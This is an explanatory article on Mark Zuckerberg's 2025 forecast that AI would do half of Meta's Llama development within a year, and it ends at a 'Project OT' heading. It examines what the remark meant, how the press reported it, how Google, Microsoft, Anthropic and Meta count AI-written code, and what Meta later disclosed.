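# Zuckerberg's 2025 forecast that AI would do half of Meta's software development within a year

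## What did Zuckerberg predict at LlamaCon?

On 29 April 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said on stage that AI might do half of "the development" within the next year. He was talking about the work on Llama, Meta's family of large language models (AI systems that produce text, including computer code), which outside developers can download and adapt. Many news outlets instead reported the remark as a forecast about all of the code at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

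Zuckerberg made the forecast at LlamaCon, Meta's first conference devoted to generative AI. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) explained that Meta had previously given Llama a slot at Connect, its general conference. At the end of the day, Zuckerberg and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, talked for about 30 minutes at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Meta's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella* (2025) described the conversation as covering "the latest trends in AI, from development to deployment".

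### Some programming terms

Programmers write software as source code, which is text stored in files. A company keeps these files in repositories, or "repos", which preserve the history of every edit. To commit code is to save it to that history. At large companies, a colleague usually reviews an edit before it takes effect. A set of edits reviewed together is a code change, which Meta calls a diff. A diff can involve one line or several thousand.

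Programmers can use AI in this process in very different ways. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. A programmer can also give a coding agent a task, such as "find out why this page loads slowly and fix it". The agent writes code, runs it, reads the errors and revises, often over many steps, before a person looks at the result. The programmer may type nothing beyond the instruction.

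### The exchange with Nadella

Zuckerberg raised the subject by asking Nadella how much of Microsoft's code AI was now writing, according to Mauran's report for the news site Mashable, *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026*. Nadella estimated "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories, and added that software had probably written all of the code in some projects. Nadella then asked Zuckerberg the same question about Meta.

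Zuckerberg said that he did not know Meta's number "off the top of his head", according to Engadget's live coverage. He then turned to what Meta was building. The "big one" for Meta, he said, was an AI and machine learning engineer "to advance the Llama development itself", according to the transcript of a clip in The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025).

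Zuckerberg made the forecast immediately afterward, beginning with the word "because". He said it was "sort of" Meta's "bet" that "in the next year", "probably, I don't know, maybe half the development" would be "done by AI as opposed to people". After that, the share would "just kind of increase from there". GeekWire (2025) printed the whole sentence, omitting only a "you know" heard in the clip.

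Zuckerberg made the forecast tentatively, calling it a bet and hedging it with "probably", "I don't know" and "maybe half". Shortened quotations lost some of this hedging. Mauran, for example, replaced "probably, I don't know" with an ellipsis. Zuckerberg also gave no figure for April 2025 and didn't say how Meta would measure the share, so nobody outside the company could tell how large a rise he was predicting.

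Later in the conversation, Zuckerberg said he expected each engineer to become "more of like a tech lead", the senior programmer who directs a team, with a "little army of agents" to do the tasks. Marquette University's archive of Zuckerberg's public appearances has a video of the whole session, listed as Zuckerberg and Nadella's *Welcome to LlamaCon 2025* (2025).

### What the wording leaves open

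Zuckerberg's forecast could reasonably be read as covering only code or all engineering work. The question was about code, but he answered about "development", which also includes deciding what to build, designing it, testing it and finding out why it fails. Developing a language model also involves preparing training data and running experiments. AI could write half of the code and still do much less than half of all this work.

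In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on the day of LlamaCon, Zuckerberg recalled an attempt to automate experiments on how Meta ranks advertisements. The system was meant to study the company's past experiments and propose new ones. But according to the transcript in Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, the advertising team already had more good ideas than it had the computing power or groups of users to test. More ideas from an AI would be of little use until they were better than the ones the team was already choosing to test.

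The evidence favours reading the forecast as being about Llama development rather than all of Meta's software development. Zuckerberg named Llama development in the sentence before the forecast and joined the two with "because". GeekWire put the remark in the same context, as did a report carried by Newsio (2025), in which Zuckerberg speaks of an AI model that can build future versions of Llama. The case for the wider reading is that Zuckerberg was answering Nadella, who had just given a figure for Microsoft as a whole and was asking for Meta's. Mauran, who covered the talk that evening, thought it "not entirely clear" which of the two Zuckerberg meant. The narrower reading complicates checking the forecast, because Meta moved on from Llama to a new model family, Muse, in 2026.

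"In the next year" most naturally means the twelve months after the conversation, which end on 29 April 2026. More loosely, it could mean the calendar year 2026, which would extend the deadline to 31 December. The forecast could also mean either that AI would do half of the work over the whole twelve months or that it would only reach that rate by the end of them. The words "increase from there" suggest a level that AI would reach at some point and then pass.

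Whether AI "did" a piece of development depends on how the work is measured. Suppose an engineer writes two sentences of instruction, an agent produces 200 lines of code, and the engineer asks for a correction and then approves the result. AI wrote all the lines, but it shared the effort with the engineer. Zuckerberg's phrase "as opposed to people" suggests a strict test, under which a person does little or nothing. His remark about tech leads suggests a looser one, since an engineer who directs agents still chooses the tasks and answers for the outcome. The looser test fits better with the way he talked about the work. It still excludes a person typing with autocomplete, as he did when he made a similar forecast to Patel.

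### How the press reported it

Most headlines omitted these doubts. Mashable's headline on the evening of 29 April was "Mark Zuckerberg wants AI to do half of Meta's coding by 2026". It changed development to coding and Llama to Meta, and presented Zuckerberg's guess as something he wanted. Read literally, "by 2026" also shortened the forecast period from twelve months to eight. Mauran described the scope more carefully in the article itself.

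On 1 May, the Indian magazine Business Today published *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), whose headline said that "50% Of Coding Will Be Done By AI In 2026" without mentioning Llama or Meta. The text said AI would write half of Meta's code within a year, which was a different deadline from the headline's. The headline also replaced Zuckerberg's "maybe" and "probably" with "will".

The Manila Times kept the word "development" in its caption but applied it to all of Meta's software. In the clip directly below, Zuckerberg talks about Llama.

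### His other forecasts of 2025

Zuckerberg had been making predictions about AI engineers since January. These predictions differ in content and date, so treating them as a single forecast causes confusion.

Zuckerberg made the earliest of these statements on Joe Rogan's podcast on 10 January, according to Fortune (2025). He said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", able to write code. This is a forecast of what AI would be able to do, and it gives no share of the work. He went on to say, according to the automatic transcript in Speak's *#2255*, that such a system would be very expensive to run at first, and that "over time" AI engineers would build "a lot of the code in our apps", including Meta's AI. Of all his statements that year, this one best supports the broad reading because it plainly covers Meta's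 products, but it doesn't specify half the code or give a date.

Two weeks later he wrote on Facebook that Meta was building an "AI engineer". According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the post on 24 January, the system would start contributing code to Meta's research and development. This is closer to the narrow reading, but again includes no number.

Zuckerberg gave a fuller account on Meta's call with investors on 29 January (Meta, 2025). He expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" an AI engineering agent with the abilities of a good mid-level engineer, and said the company that built one first would gain an advantage in AI research. When an analyst asked about the year's plans, he said he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development" in 2025. He expected the year to lay the groundwork for "a much more dramatic change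 in '26 and beyond".

The call slightly supports both readings. Zuckerberg said that the goal was to advance AI research and "our own development internally", so he could use "development" to mean engineering across the company. But he emphasized research. News reports blurred this statement too. Griffin (2025) wrote in *Meta gains after Zuckerberg predicts 'really big year' in AI* that Meta "will focus on building" such an agent, but Zuckerberg had predicted only that building one would become possible.

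Three months before LlamaCon, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that the company's AI coding assistant was helping engineers write code more quickly. Meta now wanted it "to begin generating code changes", for jobs such as automating updates to tools and improving the quality of existing code. Li was still describing AI-generated code changes as a next step, so if Zuckerberg did mean half of all Meta's development by April 2026, he was predicting a very rapid increase.

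The interview with Patel is the closest match to the LlamaCon remark in both timing and substance. Marquette's archive dates the video, Zuckerberg and Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), to 29 April, the day of the conference. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta wanted a coding agent and an AI research agent "that advances Llama research specifically", rather than a general tool for developers. He guessed that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would be writing "most of the code that's going toward these efforts".

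The interview forecast is narrow and more precise than the one on stage. It concerns the code for Meta's AI work. Zuckerberg said "I don't mean autocomplete" and described a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". Counted from the interview's publication, the forecast window runs from 29 April to 29 October 2026. The two forecasts are consistent if "development" on stage meant roughly what "code" meant in the interview. AI would then do about half the work after a year and more than half at some point in the following six months.

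Headlines broadened what Zuckerberg said in the interview, as they had with his stage remark. Patel used the interview's title to claim that AI "will write most Meta code in 18 months". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) made the same claim in its headline, although the article quoted "these efforts" and explained that Zuckerberg was referring to the company's internal AI agents.

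Engadget also accused him of pushing back his target. The article argued that in January he had promised a mid-level AI engineer in 2025, and that now the same systems would not arrive before the middle of 2026. This criticism is only partly fair, because the January forecast was about when such an engineer would exist, and the April one was about how much of the code it would write. Zuckerberg had told investors in January to expect a gap between the two. Engadget was more justified in calling such predictions "at best, advertisements", since Zuckerberg was promoting Llama to developers on the day he made the April forecast.

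## How do companies count AI-written code, and what did Microsoft and Google report?

The AI-written share of a company's code is the amount of code the company attributes to AI divided by all the code it counts. Each company chooses how to measure both amounts, so two companies whose engineers work the same way could publish very different percentages.

### Choices in the count

A company can measure AI-written code by counting characters, lines or code changes. Counting characters works well for autocomplete, because the editor can log every keystroke and accepted suggestion. Lines are easy to count in a repository. Counting code changes gives a one-line correction the same weight as a new feature of 2,000 lines.

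The result also depends on when the company counts. AI tools suggest much more code than programmers keep. Engineers at Google accepted 37% of the autocomplete suggestions they saw, according to *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024). Programmers can also delete a suggestion soon after accepting it. A count of committed code leaves out most of the suggestions that programmers reject or delete.

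A company can measure AI's share of the new code from some period or of its whole codebase. Large companies have years of code that people wrote before AI tools existed, so AI's share of the whole codebase rises far more slowly than its share of new code.

Credit is harder to assign when a person and an AI tool both work on a change. If the tool writes ten lines of a 100-line change, the company can credit AI with ten lines or label the entire change as AI-assisted. It can count AI's lines before people correct them, or only those that remain afterward.

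Suppose an engineer produces 1,000 lines of code in a week, in 20 code changes. Autocomplete supplies 300 lines, a coding agent writes 400, and the engineer types the other 300. AI contributes to 15 of the 20 changes. During review, the engineer rewrites 150 of the agent's lines by hand, which leaves the total at 1,000.

| What the company credits to AI | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete only | 300 of 1,000 lines | 30% |
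| All lines from AI tools | 700 of 1,000 lines | 70% |
| Every code change that AI touched | 15 of 20 changes | 75% |
| AI lines that survive review | 550 of 1,000 lines | 55% |

All four percentages are correct for the same week. Three of them would meet a forecast that AI would do half the work. But Zuckerberg told Patel that he did not mean autocomplete, and the agent alone wrote only 40% of the lines, or 25% after the rewriting. If the week's code went into a repository that already held 99,000 lines written by people, AI would have written at most 0.7% of the whole codebase.

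### Microsoft's estimate

Nadella's "maybe 20, 30%" at LlamaCon does not fit neatly into any row of that table. According to GeekWire, he applied it to the code "inside of our repos today", which literally means the whole codebase. He more likely meant new code, because Microsoft has been writing software since 1975 and AI would have needed to produce an enormous amount in a few years to account for a fifth of everything in its repositories.

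The rest of Nadella's sentence, "and some of our projects, are probably all written by software", is ambiguous too. Mashable's reporter took him to mean that software had written certain projects entirely. But "some of our projects" could instead describe what the 20 to 30% estimate covers, in which case Nadella gave no figure for Microsoft as a whole. A year later, TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* used the second reading, reporting that he said AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code "in some projects".

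Nadella's phrase "written by software" is also broader than "written by AI". It would include the routine code that programmers have long generated from templates using conventional programs.

In 2026, TechSpot was still using this spoken estimate as its figure for Microsoft. It also cited Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said around the time of LlamaCon that he believed AI would generate 95% of code within five years. Scott's number is a forecast, so it can't be used to update Nadella's estimate.

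### Google's figures

Google has given a longer series of figures, and its engineers have published the formula behind some of them. In one of the earliest, from 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported that 2.6% of code came from single-line autocomplete in a trial with more than 10,000 of the company's developers.

By June 2024 the share was 50%, according to Chandra and Tabachnyk. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, so 50% meant that autocomplete supplied as many characters as engineers typed. Because they left out pasted text, autocomplete supplied less than half of everything that went into the files.

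In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, as McKenna reported in *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (2024). This was much lower than the earlier figure of 50%, and such a fall in under five months would be strange at a company that was expanding its use of AI tools.

A different denominator probably explains the gap. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) adds pasted text to the denominator, except whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. By this definition, AI's share was 28.7% over four weeks in March 2025, just before LlamaCon. Leaving pastes out, as Google did in 2024, raises the share for the same four weeks to 70.6%.

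These two results show roughly how code got into the files. Of every 100 characters, AI supplied 28.7. That was 70.6% of the characters that were either supplied by AI or typed, so those two sources made up about 41 characters. Engineers therefore typed about 12 and pasted the other 59. There is a reasonable case for either counting or excluding pasted text. It is often existing code that an engineer is moving or reusing, so it may not count as new writing, but it does end up in the file, and an engineer had to choose it.

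Pichai's public figures appear to follow the definition that includes pastes. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the company's earlier figure as "around 30 percent in 2025", which is close to the 28.7%. This is an inference, since Pichai was speaking about "new code" in general and the engineers were measuring autocomplete.

The engineers' measure has its own limits. It counts code as AI-written when an engineer accepts the suggestion, regardless of what happens to the code later. It also depends on how the tool displays suggestions. When Tabachnyk and colleagues improved how the editor stored and reused recent suggestions, AI's share rose by 41% relative to its previous level, because the tool showed more suggestions and engineers accepted a larger proportion of them.

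Google's public figure then rose to 50% in the fall of 2025, and the company's chief financial officer gave about the same figure on 4 February 2026, according to Tech4Gamers' *AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New Code* (2026). On 22 April, Pichai announced that AI was generating 75% of new code, with engineers approving it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited that figure on 21 October.

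Engineers' work had also changed by then. Pichai called it "truly agentic", and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) described engineers supervising autonomous digital teams. The autocomplete formula would miss code that an agent writes without anyone typing alongside it. If Google's figure included the agents' work, the company must have been counting more than autocomplete by April 2026. Some of the increase from 30% to 75% may come from this broader count, but the public figures don't show how much.

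### Anthropic's forecast and figures

According to The Information, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, a bolder forecast than Zuckerberg's. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells a coding agent, Claude Code.

Amodei's 90% forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole when its deadline passed in September 2025. Even Google, which builds its own AI models, was at only 50% that fall. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. They estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes. These were guesses about their own work, and the average was less than half of Amodei's figure even though it included code that AI had only helped with.

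Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or added to the main version of its codebase, in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. The company explained in a footnote that their estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only production code that it could trace to Claude. People had typed less than a fifth of the total, because the tracing missed some of Claude's code and conventional code generators produced some of the remaining lines.

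Anthropic reported a higher figure as it prepared to go public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), citing an amended filing of 2 November. The original filing came out in October, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) already had a 90% figure in its headline on 27 October. "Contributions" may be a wider category than lines merged to production, so the increase since May could be smaller than it looks.

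The filing also put the average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September at more than 45 times the 2024 level, Europa Press reported. Anthropic had reported a factor of eight for the previous quarter, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity over quality. The same caution applies to the factor of 45. In a poll that March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of about four times as much output with the newest model as without AI, and the company suspected that this was somewhat high too.

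### Which figures are comparable?

Google's most comparable figures are 50% in June 2024 and 70.6% in March 2025. Both are shares of characters that cover autocomplete and leave out pasted text. They show a rise of about 20 percentage points in nine months. Comparing the 50% with the 28.7% would make it look as if Google's engineers had started using AI less.

Pichai's announcements from October 2024 to April 2026 all refer to new code at Google, so they are good evidence of a large increase. They are weaker evidence of its exact size, because Google probably switched to a broader count.

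Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Nadella's 20 to 30% and Google's 28.7% are similar figures from almost the same month, but they don't show that the two companies were level, because Google's engineers were counting characters from one kind of tool and Nadella was estimating an unspecified quantity of code written by "software". Google's 75% in April 2026 and Anthropic's 80% in May are more comparable, since both describe recent code that had passed some form of approval. However, Anthropic was counting lines and Google didn't give a unit in its announcement, so the five-point difference means little. Meta's internal targets are different again, because TechSpot described them as targets for using AI.

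None of these percentages measures what Zuckerberg forecast, which was AI's share of "the development". Tabachnyk and colleagues call AI's share of code a "proxy" for productivity and measured productivity separately. They compared about 36,000 Google developers who began using an AI editing tool during 2024 with 18,000 who did not. The tool rewrites selected code according to a short instruction. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that users completed 17.5% more code changes per month. This is a real benefit, but the figure is much smaller than any of the shares Google was publishing by then.

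### Why do companies publish these figures?

In 2024, McKenna explained, critics were accusing technology companies of promoting the benefits of their huge spending on AI without reporting tangible results. Google had investors to convince, and Pichai's figure gave it a result to report. He also said that AI-generated code "helps our engineers do more and move faster", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. Nadella gave his figure because Zuckerberg had asked him.

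Anthropic described its figures as evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development. It wanted governments and other institutions to prepare for systems that could design and build their own successors. Europa Press reported that the company discussed this acceleration as a risk in its filing, because its models might improve faster than it could evaluate them.

All three companies sell the tools whose success they are reporting, so a high share is good advertising for them. Google sells access to its Gemini models, Microsoft sells the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. In a note for investors, PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) cited the 80% figure as validation of the company's coding product. The 90% figure supports a larger claim about Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that Anthropic's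 core business plan was to use AI to build better AI.

This interest gives the companies a reason to choose a flattering count, but they have not always done so. Google's engineers published the lower figure of 28.7% alongside the 70.6%, and Anthropic published the 80% although its leaders had already claimed 90%. Anthropic also has a legal reason to be careful in its filing, because investors can sue over false statements in it. That protection is limited, because a company can give a true percentage without explaining what it counted. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard warning that no regulator has checked its accuracy.

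Companies that sell AI coding tools have more reason than others to use them, and they often get the newest versions first. Their percentages can therefore be accurate and still be far above those of an ordinary software company. The Pragmatic Engineer thought it safe to assume that Google was ahead of its competitors in using AI for its own engineering, because Gemini was a growing part of its business.

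## What has Meta disclosed about AI's share of its code?

On the earnings calls of January, April and July 2026, Meta's executives did not tell investors what share of the company's code AI wrote. They talked about how much more each engineer was producing, which can only set a minimum for AI's share. The other evidence is a set of internal targets that leaked in March 2026 and a claim in a blog post that AI agents submitted half of Meta's code changes.

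### What executives told investors

Susan Li said on Meta's earnings call of 28 January 2026, nine months after the forecast, that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the beginning of 2025 (*Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). Most of the growth came from the adoption of coding agents, which "saw a big jump" in the last quarter of 2025. Output from "power users" of AI coding tools had risen by 80% in a year. Li expected the growth to speed up over the next half-year.

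On the same call, Zuckerberg said that individual, very talented people were finishing projects that had once needed big teams. But he was more careful about dates than at LlamaCon. He thought Meta should start to see "a real acceleration" in output "over some period of time", but declined to predict "a specific quarter". This suggests that, three months before his deadline, he thought the large gains were still to come.

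Neither Zuckerberg nor the analysts mentioned the forecast on the next call, held on 29 April 2026, exactly a year after he made it. An analyst asked how much of a planned 10% staff cut was due to AI. In her answer, Li mentioned "accelerating output from our engineers" but gave no figure for the increase or for AI's share of the cut, according to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

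Zuckerberg instead gave examples of one or two people building in a week what he said would once have taken "dozens of people months". Two dozen people working for two months put in about 200 person-weeks, so he was describing a roughly hundredfold gain. Such projects must have been exceptional, because Meta had reported a 30% rise in output per engineer three months earlier.

On 29 July, Zuckerberg said AI was helping teams "ship faster" and pointed to new apps such as Forum, for Facebook groups, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Li said that agents were testing changes to how Meta ranks posts, and that more of their work had launched in the first half of the year. She also named "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons that expenses had grown by 55% in a year. AI companies bill customers by the token, a fragment of text, so Meta was evidently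 buying a lot of AI from other companies. Li didn't say how much of that AI was used for coding.

In October, Meta (2026) published third-quarter results in which Zuckerberg reported "velocity across the board", again without a number.

Meta's failure to disclose a share isn't evidence that AI was writing little of its code. Meta had less reason than Google or Anthropic to advertise a high percentage, since Zuckerberg said in April that coding tools were "not our primary focus". That explanation was weaker by July, when Meta was selling access to a model that Zuckerberg praised for its coding, and Meta still gave no figure on the call.

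### What a 30% rise in output implies

A rise in output alone does not establish AI's share of the work, but it does give a minimum if people's own output has not risen. Suppose an engineer used to produce 100 units of work a month and now produces 130 with AI. If the engineer still contributes no more than 100 units, AI must account for at least 30 of the 130, or 23%. In general, if output rises by a fraction g, AI's share is at least g/(1 + g) under the same assumption. For the power users g is 0.8, so the minimum is 44%. Output would have to double for the minimum to reach half.

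The real share could be much higher than the minimum. If the engineer hands most of the work to agents and personally produces only 26 of the 130 units, AI's share is 80%, but output has still risen by 30%. Li's figure is compatible with the half that Zuckerberg forecast and with shares well above or below it.

The minimum doesn't hold if engineers were also producing more themselves, perhaps because they had better conventional tools, fewer meetings or longer hours. Average output per engineer also rises when a company dismisses its least productive engineers. AI itself can increase how much code people write by hand, for example by finding the right file in seconds and leaving them more time to edit it.

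Li credited coding agents with only "the majority" of the growth. If the agents wrote just over half of the extra 30 units, AI's minimum share falls from 23% to about 12%.

Counting AI's earlier contributions, however, raises the estimate. Meta's engineers already had an AI coding assistant at the start of 2025. If it supplied 10 of the original 100 units, and people's output then stayed at 90, AI would now account for 40 of the 130 units, or 31%.

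The 80% figure for power users needs extra caution because engineers choose how much to use the tools. Engineers whose workload was already growing may have used AI the most, in which case some of their growth would have happened without it.

A later figure gives a much higher minimum. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, wrote in an internal post in early June 2026 that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year. With g = 2.2, the formula gives 69%. But the 220% figure covers only part of Meta's code, and engineers can raise the number of changes by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

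### What Meta may mean by "output"

The formula gives AI's share of output, but Li did not define "output". It could mean lines of code, code changes or finished pieces of work.

James Everingham, who used to run the thousand-person organization that supplies Meta's engineers with their tools, is sceptical of counting lines of code. He told Zigler in *How Meta built the agentic infrastructure* that some of the most productive developers "delete more code than they create". One measure his organization used was how long a new engineer took to submit a first code change.

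The team behind Forum measured success by counting changes that "build, pass tests, and survive review", and it too rejected code volume as a measure, according to *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The team had its agents test their own work before an engineer saw it, so that they produced less code and engineers threw less of it away. By this standard, an agent's share of the code could fall even as its work became more useful.

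If Li's "output" resembles the Forum team's measure, the 30% figure is better evidence of useful work than a count of lines would be, but it is harder to compare with the percentages from Google and Anthropic.

### The leaked targets

In March 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Meta documents that set goals for engineers' use of AI. Three of the goals concern code, according to extracts and summaries in Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI*, The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026) and People Matters.

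| Part of Meta | Period | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Central product organization | Late 2025 | Agents assist with 55% of engineers' code changes |
| Scalable Machine Learning | February 2026 | 50% to 80% of code is AI-assisted |
| Creation | First half of 2026 | 65% of engineers write more than 75% of their committed code using AI |

All three are managers' targets, so they don't show what engineers did. They also concern AI-assisted code, which is a looser category than AI-written code.

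Engineers in the central product organization could meet the target of having agents help with 55% of changes even if agents wrote only a small fraction of the code.

The Scalable Machine Learning target is the most relevant to the narrow reading of the forecast because that organization builds infrastructure for AI. But a senior engineering manager there said, "We are not tracking this via metrics", according to Briefly. Meta therefore had no firm way to tell whether the organization had reached 50%, let alone 80%.

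The Creation target is the most demanding, and it comes close to the half that Zuckerberg forecast. If all the engineers write equal amounts of code, 65% of them write three-quarters of theirs with AI, and the other 35% don't use AI, then AI is involved in about 49% of the code (0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875). If the other 35% used AI for a quarter of their code, the figure would be about 58%.

Engineers do not write equal amounts of code, though. If the 65% who met the target wrote only half of the code, AI's guaranteed share would drop to about 38%. If they wrote 80% of it, the share would be at least 60%. The higher figure is more plausible, because heavy users of AI probably write more than their colleagues, given the growth that Li reported for power users. Even so, Creation could have met its target in full without AI writing half of the code. The target period also ran until the end of June,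 two months past the strictest deadline for the forecast.

Other goals concerned how many employees used the tools at all. One was for 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt tools such as Google's Gemini and two internal ones, DevMate and Metamate. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and glasses, aimed for more than 75% adoption, according to The Daily Star's *Meta tracks employee AI usage with 'games'*. Meta also ran a voluntary game called Level Up, in which employees earned badges for using AI.

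Ian Thomas, a Meta engineer who had worked in Reality Labs, described the division's actual adoption of AI tools in a conference talk transcribed in Tessl's *AI Native DevCon 2026 London*. In mid-2025, he said, people were still doing most of the work manually, and fewer than half used AI tools every week. By January 2026 well over 80% did, and he thought the share had since reached the mid to high 90s.

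This was a rapid change, but an engineer who asks an AI one question a week and one who delegates every task both count as users. Thomas's figures are therefore consistent with almost any share of code being written by AI.

Targets and badges also give employees a reason to use AI where it does not help. An engineer short of the 75% mark could ask an agent to make edits that would be quicker by hand. Meta would then record more AI-assisted code without getting more work done, so results measured against these targets would need checking even if nobody meant to inflate them.

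### The claim that agents submitted half of the changes

Zigler's article gives the only percentage that describes an actual result. According to the article, DevMate, Meta's internal platform for agents, grew until its agents "eventually submitted 50% of all code changes". This company-wide figure matches the number in Zuckerberg's forecast.

Several problems weaken the claim. Zigler wrote it in his own words rather than quoting Everingham. He doesn't explain how the changes were counted or say when the agents reached 50%, which may have been before or after April 2026. In his headline, Meta's agent infrastructure "drives" half of the changes, which could include changes that people wrote with an agent's help. Everingham also has a commercial interest in the story because he now runs Guild.ai, which is taking the lessons of DevMate to other businesses.

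Even if the count is right, half of the changes may contain much less than half of the code. Zigler describes agents that detect a crash, write a fix and test it, and many such fixes are short. A reviewer can also reject a change that an agent submits.

The 50% could still be correct, and it does not conflict with Li's 30%. Suppose that output means code changes and that engineers once wrote all 100 of them. If the total is now 130 and agents submit half, people submit 65, about a third fewer than before, because agents have taken over some of their old work as well as adding to the total. That is plausible for a company where engineers increasingly supervise agents, but Meta would have to publish its count to confirm it.

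### From Llama to Muse

A different difficulty with the narrow reading of the forecast is that Meta changed its main model family before the year was over. Meta's Fundamental AI Research group built the first Llama model, which came out in February 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Zuckerberg said on the January call that Meta "rebuilt the foundations" of its AI program in 2025. Meta also set up a new organization that year, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model, Muse Spark, was out by the call of 29 April 2026.

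Zuckerberg's forecast named Llama, but it is reasonable to test it against the work on Muse, because he was describing how Meta would build its models and his argument didn't depend on the name. However, a new team built Muse on new foundations, so AI may have done more of the work than it would have done on Llama, simply because there was less old code to maintain.

Zuckerberg had also expected Meta to build its own AI engineer. Muse Spark arrived at the very end of the forecast year, and Muse Spark 1.1, the version he promoted for coding, came out in the summer. Before that, Meta's engineers were using Gemini alongside their internal tools. If AI did half of the development by April 2026, other companies' models may have done much of it. That would still fit the forecast's wording, "done by AI as opposed to people", but not Zuckerberg's plan for Meta to build the AI.

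On the anniversary call, an analyst asked whether the lab would pursue code writing and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zuckerberg replied that self-improvement was essential for any leading lab, but he spoke of it as a future step. He said models could still learn from people and "at some point" would have to improve themselves.

He added that people "conflate coding with self-improvement more than they should", since coding is only one part of self-improvement. If he is right, even a published figure for Muse's code would test only part of his forecast.

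## How much of Meta's development work did AI take over?

By June 2026, AI was probably making most of the code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure. But the number of new features reaching users had grown far less than the number of code changes, and employees were spending more time repairing failures. AI had taken over much of the coding and a smaller, unknown part of the rest of development.

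### What development includes besides code

Coding is only one stage of development, so AI can write most of the code and still do less than half of the work. The example below uses invented numbers for a feature that took a team 100 hours before AI began doing part of the job.

| Stage | Hours before AI | Share AI takes over | Hours AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 10 | 0% | 0 |
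| Design | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Writing code | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| Review | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Testing | 15 | 40% | 6 |
| Release | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Repair | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 32 |

AI writes 80% of the code here but takes over only 32% of the work. Even if it wrote all the code and did all the testing, it would reach only 47%. The result depends heavily on how much of the job was coding. If a team used to spend 70 of its 100 hours writing code, 80% of the code would account for 56 hours, more than half the work.

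In November 2026, Brian Yang explained how OpenAI had used coding agents to build ChatGPT's advertising product without people writing any code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). Engineers managed the agents, and the project needed several layers of tests, isolated environments to contain the agents, and batch reviews of their changes. Wolff, in *Engineering at AI Speed*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, where the Claude Code team used its own tools to produce 90% of its production code and the bottleneck had moved from writing code to deciding how to structure the software.

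Meta was also using AI at other stages of development, so counting code can miss some of AI's work. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes using language models to catch bugs before a code change takes effect. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up kernels, the small programs that do an AI model's basic calculations on a chip. Meta reported that the agent cut weeks of expert work to hours.

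Another Meta agent investigates failures. @Scale's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026) reports that it had handled more than 1,000 incidents in the company's recommendation systems and had cut the time from detecting a problem to containing it by 60%. The agent's conclusions matched those of senior engineers about 80% of the time. These are Meta's own results from selected areas, and they don't show what share of the company's total testing or repair work AI was doing.

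### Project OT

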